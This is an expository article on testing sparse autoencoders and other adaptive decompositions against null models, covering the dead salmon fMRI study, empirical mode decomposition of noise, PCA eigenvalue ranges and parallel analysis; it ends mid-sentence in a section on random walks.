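# Testing decompositions of neural networks against noise, random networks and chance

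## What is an adaptive decomposition, and why does it need a null model?

A decomposition splits data into simpler parts that add back up to the original, or nearly so. An adaptive decomposition searches for parts that fit the data instead of taking them from a list fixed in advance. Researchers who study neural networks' internals rely heavily on such methods, especially the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a network's internal numbers as a short sum of learned directions. The resulting parts often look orderly and are easy to name. But a search for parts that fit will usually find some in any data, so an orderly result is not enough to show that the network contains the structure. The usual check is to run the same analysis on a null model, a version of the system or data that keeps some properties and destroys the one in dispute. If the result is much the same, the original result is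 poor evidence for the claim.

### The dead salmon

The best-known warning about skipping such checks comes from brain imaging. According to Live Science's *Dead Salmon 'Responds' to Pictures of People*, Craig Bennett and colleagues at Dartmouth College put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner in 2005 while developing scanning protocols. Bennett returned to the data in 2008 for a talk on false positives, and the results were presented at a conference in June 2009.

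Functional MRI (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, a stand-in for neural activity, in thousands of small blocks called voxels. The experimenters showed the fish photographs of people in social situations, with rests in between, and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They then tested whether each voxel's signal differed between photographs and rest. (This comparison could not show that a voxel tracked emotion, though later accounts often describe the voxels that way.) A voxel counted as active if its p-value was below 0.001 and it belonged to a group of at least three such voxels. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* describes 0.001, uncorrected for the number of tests, as the common standard in early fMRI work. The conference poster, *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (Bennett, Baird and colleagues,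 2009), reported that 16 of 8,064 voxels passed, including a cluster inside the brain cavity.

When there is no real effect, about one voxel in a thousand will still pass a threshold of 0.001, so 8,064 tests should yield about eight false positives. If the voxels were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.999^8064, or about 99.97%. But neighbouring voxels share much of their signal, and standard processing blurs them together further. False positives therefore tend to form clusters, so requiring a minimum cluster size gives little protection.

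Two kinds of correction deal with this. One limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of any false positive across all the tests. Its simplest form, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here would lower it from 0.05 to about 0.000006. The other limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. In the journal article that followed the poster, Bennett and colleagues applied a correction of each kind, and no voxel passed, even when they relaxed both limits to 0.25. Every major fMRI package already included such corrections, but only 74% of the relevant 2008 articles in the journal *NeuroImage* used one, and at one conference poster session the figure was 21%.

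Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Go Figure* that the salmon study had one message, to correct for multiple comparisons, and that people who still cite it as proof that fMRI is unreliable are misreading it. They scanned another salmon, showed it a flashing checkerboard, and again found clusters before the correction and none after it.

A second fault of that period is more relevant to adaptive methods. Suppose a researcher picks out the voxels that correlate best with fear, then reports how strongly those same voxels correlate with fear. The correlation will be large because the researcher selected for it. Science News' *Trawling the brain* describes a survey by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues that found some form of this error in 42% of the 2008 fMRI papers in five leading journals. Selection of this kind is a normal part of an adaptive decomposition.

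### Fixed and adaptive bases

The Fourier transform is the standard example of a decomposition with fixed parts. It writes a signal of $N$ samples as a sum of waves:

$$x(t) = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} c_k \, e^{2\pi i k t/N}$$

The waves are the same whether the signal is a heartbeat or radio static. Only the coefficients $c_k$ depend on the data, so we can work out beforehand that white noise should give random coefficients, with no frequency stronger on average than any other.

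Empirical mode decomposition, a signal-processing method that Huang and colleagues introduced in 1998, extracts its components, called intrinsic mode functions, from the signal itself instead of using a fixed list of waves. *Noise Corruption of Empirical Mode Decomposition and Its Effect on Instantaneous Frequency* (2010) explains that each new decomposition defines a new basis. *Data-Driven Time-Frequency Analysis* (2012) builds on the idea by searching a very large dictionary of possible intrinsic mode functions for the combination that represents the signal with the fewest. The advantage is that a signal whose frequency drifts may need many Fourier waves but only one adaptive component. However, the components reflect the search as well as the signal, and empirical mode decomposition turns even white noise into a tidy series of oscillations.

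### Activations, and features as directions

A neural network turns an input into an output through successive layers of arithmetic, and the numbers it computes along the way are called activations. In a language model, each token (a word or a piece of one) has a list of activations at each layer. This list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number. In Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, the vector passed between layers has 2,304 entries.

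The obvious approach is to read the network one unit, or neuron, at a time. This often fails. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential study from the AI company Anthropic, describe a single neuron that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation is superposition: a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. The directions have to overlap, which does little harm as long as only a few features are active at once. On this hypothesis an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ is approximately

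$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_{j} a_j \mathbf{f}_j$$

where the $\mathbf{f}_j$ are the feature directions and most of the coefficients $a_j$ are zero. Nobody knows the directions in advance, so a method has to estimate them from the activations, and this is where adaptivity enters the study of neural networks.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with one hidden layer that learns to reproduce activations from a code in which few entries differ from zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write the basic version as an encoder and a decoder:

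$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}) + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, adds an offset, and replaces every negative result with zero (the ReLU function). This gives the sparse code $\mathbf{z}$. Each entry of $\mathbf{z}$ belongs to one latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction. The decoder adds up the directions, each multiplied by its entry in the code, to form the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. (Many papers call latents "features", which blurs the line between what the SAE has learned and what the network is supposed to contain.) Training adjusts both matrices and both offsets to reduce the loss

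$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the $L_1$ penalty, is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in the code, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how much error to accept for a sparser code. The real aim is to limit the number of active latents, $L_0$, but that number changes in jumps, which makes it hard to optimise directly. The $L_1$ penalty is an imperfect substitute that also shrinks every active latent towards zero.

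The TopK variant does without the penalty. Its encoder keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero:

$$\mathbf{z} = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_{\text{pre}})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2$$

The researcher now chooses the number of active latents outright, and training has only the reconstruction error to reduce.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trains SAEs with 73,728 latents on Gemma-2-2B, 32 for every dimension of the activations. The two matrices of such an SAE hold about 340 million adjustable numbers. Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Because SAEs have so many adjustable numbers, we need to ask what they would find in activations without any learned structure.

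### How researchers score a decomposition

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}]\|_2^2}$$

A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on always guessing the average activation vector. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents, only one of them active at a time ($k = 1$), could assign a separate latent to every possible activation vector. It would score 1, but its dictionary would have no structure. Real SAEs are far from this limit, but at any size good reconstruction is weak evidence of anything else, because training optimises for it. Measuring reconstruction on fresh text guards against memorised quirks of the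 training sample, but not against correlations in the text that pass through the network's layers whether or not those layers have learned anything.

The auto-interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict where a latent is active from a written description of it. Bills and colleagues introduced a version for single neurons in 2023. GPT-4 read passages on which a neuron was active, wrote a short description, and then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The score was the correlation between predicted and true activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) made the procedure cheap enough for whole dictionaries. Its explainer model reads 40 snippets of 32 tokens each and writes the description. A scorer model then receives the description and new snippets, and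 judges either whether the latent is active anywhere in a snippet ("detection") or whether it is active on the highlighted tokens ("fuzzing"). If half of the test cases are positive, random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

A description can score well even if it is too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a case from the earlier work in which activity occurred at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the description "all instances of 'stop'" still scored well. Better scoring would not distinguish activity patterns produced by training from those produced by chance, because the score only compares a description with a pattern of activity. A latent that is active on one common word will be easy to describe either way.

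Probes, saliency maps and circuits raise the same problem. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from activations. A saliency map scores each part of an input, such as each pixel of an image, by how much it appears to matter to the output. A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism behind a behaviour.

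### Null models and p-values

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 times in 100 tosses and someone claims that it is biased. The null model is a fair coin tossed 100 times, which keeps everything about the experiment except the bias. The test statistic, the number being compared, is the count of heads. The p-value is the probability that the null model gives a test statistic at least as large as the observed one. A fair coin gives 60 or more heads with probability 0.028, so the p-value is 0.028. It is not the probability that the coin is fair, and it does not measure the size of the bias.

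Suppose someone tosses 1,000 fair coins 100 times each and reports only the one with the most heads, which has 66. Under a null model of a single fair coin, 66 heads has a p-value of about 0.0009. But the best of 1,000 fair coins shows 66 or more heads about 59% of the time, so the result is unremarkable under a null model that includes the search.

An adaptive decomposition is also a search, over far more candidates, and no simple formula gives the null result for an SAE, so the whole procedure has to be run on the null model. To learn what an SAE finds in structureless activations, one trains a new SAE on them and scores it the same way. Passing those activations through the SAE already trained on the real network would leave out the search.

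Testing a network also requires deciding what "nothing there" means. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adapts the fish experiment to BERT, a language model, with all its weights randomised. It uses 300 sentences from film reviews and tests each of the main axes of variation in each layer for correlation with sentiment. Some pass at p < 0.05, and a probe on the same activations also reaches a nontrivial accuracy. The paper deliberately omits the correction for multiple comparisons, which would probably remove the individual correlations. It argues that the harder cases are effects that are large relative to chance but no larger than the same method finds in a randomised network. A stricter threshold does not help with these, because chance is the wrong null model for them.

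### Three comparisons

The most direct alternative is a random network, which has the same architecture as the real one but random, untrained weights. Anything the method finds there cannot come from learning, but it can still come from the input, because activations depend on both the text and how the network processes it. Bricken and colleagues ran an early, similar control by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer model. The SAE they trained on the shuffled model had many latents that were each active on a single token, such as "file" or "nature", and others they could not interpret. They concluded from inspecting the latents of this one small model that training creates richer structure than the text alone.

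One can also leave the system alone and alter the data. Science News describes an fMRI study of a language task by Bradley Schlaggar and colleagues, who found 13 brain regions that differed between men and women. When they scrambled the groups into random mixtures of both sexes and repeated the analysis, 14 regions differed. Shuffling labels breaks the link between the data and the property being studied but leaves the rest intact. Other alterations break other links, so the claim being tested depends on what is scrambled.

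The remaining comparison repeats the run with a different seed, the number that fixes random choices such as starting weights. It tests whether a component depends on an accident of one run, though it is not strictly a null model because it destroys nothing. Bricken and colleagues trained two transformers that differed only in their seed, and then trained an SAE on each. A latent for Arabic script in one SAE had a close match in the other, with a correlation of 0.91 between their activity. Such agreement is evidence that a latent is not an accident of one run. But both runs share the training text and the method, so a pattern that comes from either will also recur. A latent for the word "nature", for example, might appear under every seed and in the random network.

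## What does empirical mode decomposition find in white noise?

White noise is a sequence of independent random values. Empirical mode decomposition (EMD) splits it into a short series of smooth oscillations, each with about half the frequency of the one before. Principal component analysis and other common methods also return components from noise, but EMD is a good case to study first because researchers measured in detail what it does to noise and built a significance test from the measurements. Later work identified the assumptions behind that test.

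### The sifting algorithm

EMD writes a signal as a sum of intrinsic mode functions (IMFs). Huang and Wu (2008), in *A Review on Hilbert-Huang Transform*, define an IMF by two conditions. The number of extrema (local maxima and minima) and the number of zero crossings must be equal or differ by one, and the curves that trace its peaks and its troughs must average to zero at every point. The algorithm reaches such a function by a repeated subtraction called sifting:

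1. Find every local maximum and minimum of the signal $x(t)$.
2. Draw a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through the maxima to form an upper envelope $u(t)$, and another through the minima to form a lower envelope $l(t)$.
3. Subtract the average of the two envelopes from the signal:
$$h(t) = x(t) - \frac{u(t) + l(t)}{2}$$
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on $h(t)$ until it meets a stopping rule. The result is the first IMF, $c_1(t)$.
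5. Subtract $c_1(t)$ from the signal and start again on the remainder, $r_1(t) = x(t) - c_1(t)$. Finish when the remainder has at most one extremum.

If a signal is a fast ripple of height 1 on top of a slow wave, the upper envelope runs about 1 above the slow wave and the lower envelope about 1 below it, so their average is roughly the slow wave. Subtracting this average from the signal leaves the ripple as the first IMF, and the slow wave goes into the remainder. Real data usually need more than one pass, because a small hump on a steep slope may become a local maximum only after the subtraction and must then be handled in the next pass.

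The components and the final remainder always add up to the original signal:

$$x(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j(t) + r_n(t)$$

Perfect reconstruction follows from the subtractions alone, so it isn't evidence that the components are real. That they look like oscillations isn't evidence either, because any jagged sequence has maxima and minima. The algorithm extracts another IMF as long as the remainder has enough of them, so its output can't show that a signal contains no oscillations.

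The stopping rule in step 4 leaves the most room for choice. One version stops when two successive passes differ by less than a preset amount:

$$\frac{\sum_t |h_{k-1}(t) - h_k(t)|^2}{\sum_t h_{k-1}(t)^2} < \varepsilon$$

Another criterion stops the sifting when the numbers of extrema and zero crossings differ by at most one and stay the same for $S$ passes in a row. Huang and Wu recommend an $S$ between 3 and 8 based on tests, but concede that "any selection is ad hoc".

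### Periods that double

Zhaohua Wu and Norden Huang ran EMD on a million points of white noise for *A study of the characteristics of white noise* (2004). They divided the length of the series by the number of maxima in each IMF to get its mean period. The first four IMFs had mean periods of 2.881, 5.946, 11.98 and 24.02 samples.

| IMF | Mean period (samples) | Maxima in a million points | Ratio to previous period |
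|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.881 | 347,042 | – |
| 2 | 5.946 | 168,176 | 2.06 |
| 3 | 11.98 | 83,456 | 2.02 |
| 4 | 24.02 | 41,632 | 2.00 |

We can predict the first IMF's period without running EMD. Among three independent random values, the middle one is the largest a third of the time, so white noise has a maximum every three samples on average. The first IMF has slightly more maxima than this, which fits with sifting turning hidden humps into new maxima. The later doubling of the period is harder to explain because EMD is defined only as an algorithm, with no formula for its output. The evidence for the doubling comes from simulation.

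Flandrin, Rilling and Gonçalvés (2004), in *Empirical Mode Decomposition as a Filter Bank*, independently found the same pattern in a wider class of noise. They used fractional Gaussian noise, which is controlled by the Hurst exponent $H$, a number between 0 and 1. At $H = 0.5$ it is white noise. Below 0.5, a high value tends to be followed by a low one. Above 0.5, high values tend to cluster, so the series drifts slowly up and down. For each $H$ from 0.1 to 0.9, they generated 5,000 series of 512 points, ran EMD on each, and averaged the frequency spectrum of each IMF over the 5,000 runs.

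The average spectra formed a filter bank, a set of filters that each let through one band of frequencies. The first IMF took roughly the upper half of the frequency range, though it also let through a fair amount from the lower half. Each later IMF took about the upper half of what was left. Engineers call such a bank dyadic, because each band sits at half the frequency of its neighbour. Flandrin, Gonçalvès and Rilling (2005), in *EMD Equivalent Filter Banks, from Interpretation to Applications*, measured the factor between neighbouring IMFs by counting zero crossings, and fitted it with

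$$\rho_H \approx 2.01 + 0.2\left(H - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + 0.12\left(H - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

This gives about 1.95 at $H = 0.1$ and 2.11 at $H = 0.9$, so the doubling hardly depends on the kind of noise. When they shifted and rescaled the spectra of IMFs 2 to 6, the curves nearly coincided, apart from some disagreement at low frequencies.

A fixed wavelet decomposition, whose building blocks are stretched copies of one short wave, splits noise in much the same way. White noise has no preferred scale, so the regular spacing must come from the algorithm, even though EMD is an adaptive method meant to take its components from the data. A second experiment by Flandrin and colleagues also suggests that the algorithm shapes the components. They decomposed 5,000 copies of a single sharp pulse, each with a little noise added, and averaged the resulting IMFs. The averages were stretched copies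 of one shape, very close to a wavelet built from cubic splines. That shape may well come from their version of EMD, which also used cubic splines to draw its envelopes.

The number of components isn't informative either. *Novel data analysis techniques in coronal seismology* (Anfinogentov, Antolin and colleagues, 2021), a review of methods for studying waves in the Sun's outer atmosphere, gives the number as about $\log_2 N$ for a series of $N$ points. That is 9 for 512 points, and every 512-point noise series in the filter-bank experiments gave at least seven. Recording for twice as long should add about one more component, whatever the source of the data.

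So when the periods of successive components roughly double, the components may be noise. One analysis of the Sun's radio emission produced components with periods of 22, 46 and 96 days. Noise alone would give much the same spacing, though each component might still have a physical cause.

### From noise to a significance test

If noise always produces IMFs, the useful comparison is between the IMFs of the data and the IMFs of noise. Wu and Huang compared their energy, meaning the average squared value of the component:

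$$E_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} c_k(t)^2$$

White noise has a flat spectrum: every frequency carries the same power $S$ on average. Suppose that IMF $k$ covers the band from $f_k/\sqrt{2}$ to $\sqrt{2} f_k$, a factor of two in frequency, around a central frequency $f_k = 1/P_k$, where $P_k$ is its mean period. Then its expected energy is the power in that band:

$$\bar{E}_k = \int_{f_k/\sqrt{2}}^{\sqrt{2} f_k} S \, df = \frac{S}{\sqrt{2}\,P_k}$$

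Energy times period is therefore constant. Each IMF has twice the period and half the energy of the previous one, so the IMFs of white noise should fall on a straight line with slope −1 on a plot of log energy against log period.

A single noise series will scatter around this line, and the test needs to know by how much. Wu and Huang found that the values within each IMF appeared to follow a normal distribution. The sum of the squares of $\nu$ independent standard normal values follows a chi-squared distribution with $\nu$ degrees of freedom. A white noise series of $N$ points contains $N$ independent values, and an IMF that holds a share $\bar{E}_k$ of the total energy should account for the same share of them. With the total energy scaled to 1, this gives

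$$N E_k \sim \chi^2_{\nu}, \qquad \nu = N\bar{E}_k$$

The 1st and 99th percentiles of this distribution form a band around the line. An IMF above the band has more energy than a comparable IMF from white noise would have in 99 of 100 cases.

Suppose an invented climate record has 1,024 monthly values, scaled to have variance 1, and one of its IMFs has a mean period of 48 months. This scaling makes $S = 2$, so the expected energy under white noise is $1.41/48$, or about 0.029, which corresponds to about 30 degrees of freedom. The 1st and 99th percentiles of the chi-squared distribution are then 15.0 and 50.9, and dividing both by 1,024 gives a band from 0.015 to 0.050. An IMF with an energy of 0.080 would pass because it is above the band, but an energy of 0.040 would fail because it is inside the band, even though it is a third more than expected.

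The band widens with the period because a slow component contains fewer independent values. The threshold for an IMF with a period of 6 months would be less than 25% above the expected energy, compared with 70% for the one at 48 months. The record would also yield about ten IMFs. If each independently has a 1% chance of passing by luck, at least one will pass in about 10% of pure noise records, which is a smaller version of the salmon study's multiple comparisons problem.

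Wu and Huang illustrated the test on the Southern Oscillation Index, a record of the difference in air pressure across the tropical Pacific, which shifts with El Niño. Huang and Wu later applied it to a satellite record of temperature in the lower atmosphere, plotting the energy of six IMFs against the white-noise band.

### Setting the noise level

In the invented example, the total energy of the record set the height of the line. A real record mixes noise with other things, and nobody knows the proportions beforehand. A common shortcut is to assume that the first IMF, the fastest, is all noise, and to draw the line through its energy.

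Any mistake about the first IMF carries over to all the others. If a genuine fast oscillation adds to its energy, the line sits too high and real components fail the test. If someone smoothed the data before the analysis, the first IMF is too weak and the line sits too low. If the line were 20% too low in the climate example, the upper limit at 48 months would fall from 0.050 to 0.040, and an IMF with an energy of 0.045 would pass the test even though that energy is ordinary for noise.

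The first IMF is also an odd choice of reference because, in the experiments of Flandrin and colleagues, it let through a broad range of high frequencies at every value of $H$, while each of the others let through a single band. Fitting a line through several later IMFs avoids this problem, but the later IMFs are more likely to contain the signal.

### Stopping rules and the shape of the components

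The stopping rule affects the components. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2003) explain in *A confidence limit for the empirical mode decomposition and Hilbert spectral analysis* that too few passes leave small waves on top of larger ones, while too many even out the height of the oscillations until a component that really grew and faded has a nearly constant amplitude. Each value of $S$ gives a somewhat different set of IMFs from the same data, and Huang, Wu and colleagues accept that there is no objective way to pick the best set.

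Their remedy was to run EMD with a range of stopping rules, discard the sets whose components overlapped too much, and report the mean and spread of the rest. Huang and Wu's review did this for the satellite temperature record, using eight values of $S$ from 5 to 12. The first four IMFs hardly changed, while the last two varied more. This is a useful check on whether a component depends on an arbitrary setting, but it doesn't replace the comparison with noise, because a component can be stable under every reasonable stopping rule and still be the kind that EMD extracts from noise.

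Stopping rules also affect the normal distribution on which the chi-squared band depends. Schlotthauer, Torres and colleagues (2009), in *EMD of Gaussian White Noise*, pointed out that the earlier work had judged normality by looking at histograms, without a formal test. They generated 1,048,576 values of Gaussian white noise and cut them into windows ranging from 1,024 points to the full length. They ran EMD on each window, capping the number of sifting passes at various values from 5 to 50 or leaving it uncapped.

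For windows of 1,024 points, a standard test rejected normality for every IMF at every cap (p < 0.001). For the full series, it failed to reject normality in only five cases: the sixth IMF with a cap of 10, the third, fourth and fifth with a cap of 15, and the sixth again with a cap of 25. After five passes, the distributions had a sharp central peak and heavy tails, close to a Laplace distribution. With unlimited sifting of the long series, they flattened and split into two or three humps. When a normal shape appeared, it was between these two stages. Wu and Huang had stopped at ten passes, close to where the normal shape appeared.

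It is less clear how much this harms the test. With a million points, a normality test will detect departures too small to matter, and Huang and Wu report that the formula for the band agreed with simulated noise. But the departures seen with few sifting passes could matter. If the values in an IMF were independent and followed a Laplace distribution, the standard deviation of its energy would be about 1.6 times what the normal distribution implies. The band would then be too narrow, and too many noise components would be counted as signal. With heavy sifting, the flattened distributions would tend to make the band too wide.

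Simulation needs no assumption about the distribution within an IMF. The researcher generates many noise series of the same length as the data, runs EMD on each with the same settings, and reads the percentiles directly from the resulting energies, which automatically include the effects of the stopping rule. Huang and Wu describe this approach, which several groups have used, and mention only computing time as a drawback. Anfinogentov and colleagues warn that removing a trend or suppressing noise can cause false detections by introducing new time scales, so the simulated series should go through the same preparation as the data.

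### White noise as the wrong null model

Even a perfect simulation of white noise answers only one question: does this component have more energy than white noise would give it? For many natural records the answer is yes for an uninteresting reason. Their random variation is stronger at low frequencies, and such noise is called coloured. Its power follows

$$S(f) \propto \frac{1}{f^{\alpha}}$$

where $\alpha = 0$ is white noise, $\alpha = 1$ is pink and $\alpha = 2$ is red. A running total of white noise, in which each value equals the last one plus a random step, is red. It wanders in long swells that are easy to mistake for cycles.

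EMD splits coloured noise into roughly doubling periods too, but the energies differ. Repeating the integral with the new spectrum gives

$$\bar{E}_k \propto \int_{f_k/\sqrt{2}}^{\sqrt{2} f_k} \frac{df}{f^{\alpha}} \propto P_k^{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \bar{E}_k P_k^{1-\alpha} = \text{constant}$$

For white noise this is the earlier rule that energy is inversely proportional to period. For pink noise every IMF has about the same energy, and for red noise the energy rises in proportion to the period. Suppose we test pink noise against a white-noise line that matches the energy of its IMF at a period of 3 samples. At a period of 48 samples, the line is 16 times lower but the IMF's energy is the same, so the IMF has 16 times the expected energy. Red noise would have 256 times. In the climate example a factor of 1.7 was enough to pass. Almost every slow component of such a record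 would therefore count as significant in a test against white noise, and a stricter threshold would exclude few of them.

This problem is acute in solar physics, where pulsations in flares may last only a few cycles and the background is rarely white. Anfinogentov and colleagues describe a version of the test that Dmitrii Kolotkov and colleagues published in 2016 to deal with it. This version estimates $\alpha$ by fitting the power law to the energies and periods of the IMFs, then draws a chi-squared band around the fitted curve. Neighbouring values are correlated in coloured noise, so the simple rule for the degrees of freedom no longer holds, and Kolotkov's group found them from simulated noise instead.

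The review gives an example from a solar facula, a bright magnetic patch on the Sun's surface. EMD split the record of its average magnetic field into ten oscillatory components. Only one, an oscillation whose period lengthened from about 80 to 230 minutes, stood outside the noise bands. Without the noise test, the other nine could also have been taken for real oscillations. In ultraviolet recordings of a quiet region of the Sun, most components fell within the range expected of white noise at short periods and coloured noise at longer ones. Above a sunspot, components with periods of two to four minutes clearly exceeded that range and matched an oscillation that other methods had already found there, which shows that the test does not reject everything.

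The coloured-noise test estimates the noise from the same record that may contain the signal, so a strong oscillation can pull the fitted noise curve towards it. The test also assumes that the background follows a power law. Some climate researchers have instead used a null model in which each value is a fraction of the previous one plus a random step, and a component might pass against one null model but fail against the other. Another option is to simulate noise with the same autocorrelation as the data (the correlation between values a given time apart), but a real cycle also contributes to the autocorrelation, so the simulated noise may reproduce part of the effect being tested.

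Anfinogentov, Kolotkov and colleagues add two practical limits to the test. It is unreliable for an IMF with too few cycles, which they advise treating as part of the trend. It can also fail when EMD mixes very different time scales in one IMF or spreads one time scale over several, because the rule linking energy and period assumes that each IMF has its own band. Ensemble EMD partly fixes the second problem. It adds fresh white noise to the data many times, decomposes each noisy copy, and averages the matching IMFs. The added noise makes EMD act like the regular filter bank that Flandrin and colleagues observed, so each part of the signal falls into the band that matches its time scale.

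## Why do other decompositions also find components in noise?

The doubling periods of EMD come from how it sifts a signal, so methods that work differently may not produce them. Much of what other decompositions find in noise has three more general causes: too few samples for the number of dimensions, correlation between successive samples, and an objective that selects for the property researchers later report. Statisticians have derived formulas for all three in methods much simpler than the SAE, and these formulas roughly indicate how much each cause matters for a dictionary with tens of thousands of latents.

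### Too few samples: principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which data vary most. Suppose we have $N$ samples, each a vector of $n$ numbers, and subtract the average vector from all of them. With the samples as the rows of a matrix $X$, the sample covariance matrix is

$$\hat{\Sigma} = \frac{1}{N} X^{\mathsf T} X$$

The principal components are the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the data along its component. The first component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones.

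Now let the data be pure noise, with every number independent and of variance 1. The true variance is 1 in every direction, so no direction deserves to come first. But the sample covariance contains random errors, and PCA picks out the directions in which those errors happen to add up. When $N$ and $n$ are both large, the eigenvalues spread over the Marchenko–Pastur range, which depends only on the number of dimensions per sample:

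$$(1-\sqrt{\gamma})^2 \le \lambda \le (1+\sqrt{\gamma})^2, \qquad \gamma = \frac{n}{N}$$

If $\gamma \le 1$, and we write $\lambda_-$ and $\lambda_+$ for the two ends of the range, the density of eigenvalues between them is

$$f(\lambda) = \frac{\sqrt{(\lambda_+ - \lambda)(\lambda - \lambda_-)}}{2\pi\gamma\lambda}$$

For 1,000 samples in 500 dimensions, $\gamma$ is 0.5 and the eigenvalues run from about 0.09 to 2.91. The first component seems to have 34 times the variance of the last, although the true value is 1 for both. More data narrows the range, but slowly:

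| Samples in 500 dimensions | Smallest eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 2.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.86 | 1.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.96 | 1.05 |

The range hardly depends on how the individual values are distributed. Dobriban and Owen (2017) mention in *Deterministic parallel analysis* that theory developed for Gaussian data works very well on genetic data that take only the values 0, 1 and 2. The largest eigenvalue is also very stable. By a formula they quote, the scale of its random fluctuations is about 0.023 in the example with 1,000 samples. Repeating the analysis on fresh noise would give a first component with almost the same variance but a completely different direction. Agreement between two datasets is therefore evidence of structure only if the directions agree.

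### Horn's parallel analysis

The Kaiser criterion, an old rule for choosing components, scales every variable to variance 1 and keeps each component whose eigenvalue exceeds 1. The Marchenko–Pastur density predicts that about 42% of the eigenvalues in the example exceed 1, so the rule would keep around 210 components of pure noise.

In 1965 Horn proposed comparing the eigenvalues with those of noise instead, a method known as parallel analysis:

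1. Compute the eigenvalues of the real data.
2. Generate a dataset of the same size in which each variable has the same variance as before but is independent of the others.
3. Compute its eigenvalues, and repeat with many such datasets.
4. Keep the first component if its eigenvalue is greater than, say, 95% of the simulated first eigenvalues. (Horn used their average as the threshold.)
5. Compare the second eigenvalue with the simulated second eigenvalues, and continue until a component fails.

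A popular version by Buja and Eyuboglu replaces the simulated values in step 2 with the real values, shuffled separately within each column. Shuffling preserves each variable's distribution but removes its relation to the others. Dobriban and Owen describe a default of 19 shuffled datasets, where the real eigenvalue must exceed all 19 shuffled ones. If the data are pure noise, the real eigenvalue is the largest of the 20 about one time in 20.

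*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) used this test on AI models' benchmark scores. In a set of six benchmarks, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, so the Kaiser criterion would have kept a second component. Parallel analysis rejected that component because the 95th percentile of the second eigenvalue across 10,000 shuffled datasets was 1.92. The first eigenvalue exceeded the 99th percentile in all seven analyses in the paper.

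Parallel analysis was in use for about fifty years before anyone explained mathematically why it works. *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA* (Dobriban, 2017) proved that under certain conditions it reliably selects the large components, because shuffling leaves the noise unchanged and destroys the signal. The same paper proved that it misses smaller components, partly because shuffling spreads a very strong component's variance over the noise instead of removing it, which raises the threshold for the others. In stock returns, for example, the tendency of many stocks to rise and fall together can hide smaller patterns. Dobriban and Owen address this by estimating each accepted component and subtracting it before testing the next.

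Sampling error in the data as a whole is negligible for the SAE that Korznikov and colleagues trained. They used 500 million tokens, with activations of 2,304 dimensions, so $\gamma$ is about 0.000005. If the tokens were independent, the eigenvalues of pure noise would all lie between 0.996 and 1.004.

Sampling noise still matters for some latents, because a latent's direction is fitted mainly to the tokens on which it is active. A latent that is active on one token in a million has only 500 active examples, fewer than the number of dimensions. In 500 samples of pure noise with 2,304 dimensions, the direction with the most variance would have about 9.9 times its true variance by chance. The rarest latents in a large dictionary are therefore the most likely to have fitted noise.

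### Correlated samples: the random walk

The Marchenko–Pastur range assumes independent samples. Many datasets record something that changes gradually, and PCA can find a few dominant components in such data even when every step is random.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, analysed a random walk, the many-dimensional counterpart of the red noise in the previous section:

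$$\mathbf{x}_t = \mathbf{x}_{t-1} + \boldsymbol{\xi}_t$$

They took the case in which the number of dimensions is much larger than the number of steps, $N$. The steps are then almost exactly at right angles to one another. If we scale them to length 1, the inner product of two positions is just the number of steps they share:

$$\mathbf{x}_s \cdot \mathbf{x}_t \approx \min(s,t)$$

The right-hand side contains no randomness. Every such walk has nearly the same table of inner products, and this table fixes everything PCA reports except how the components are oriented in space. After subtracting the average position, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed that for long walks the eigenvectors of the table approach cosine waves, with eigenvalues

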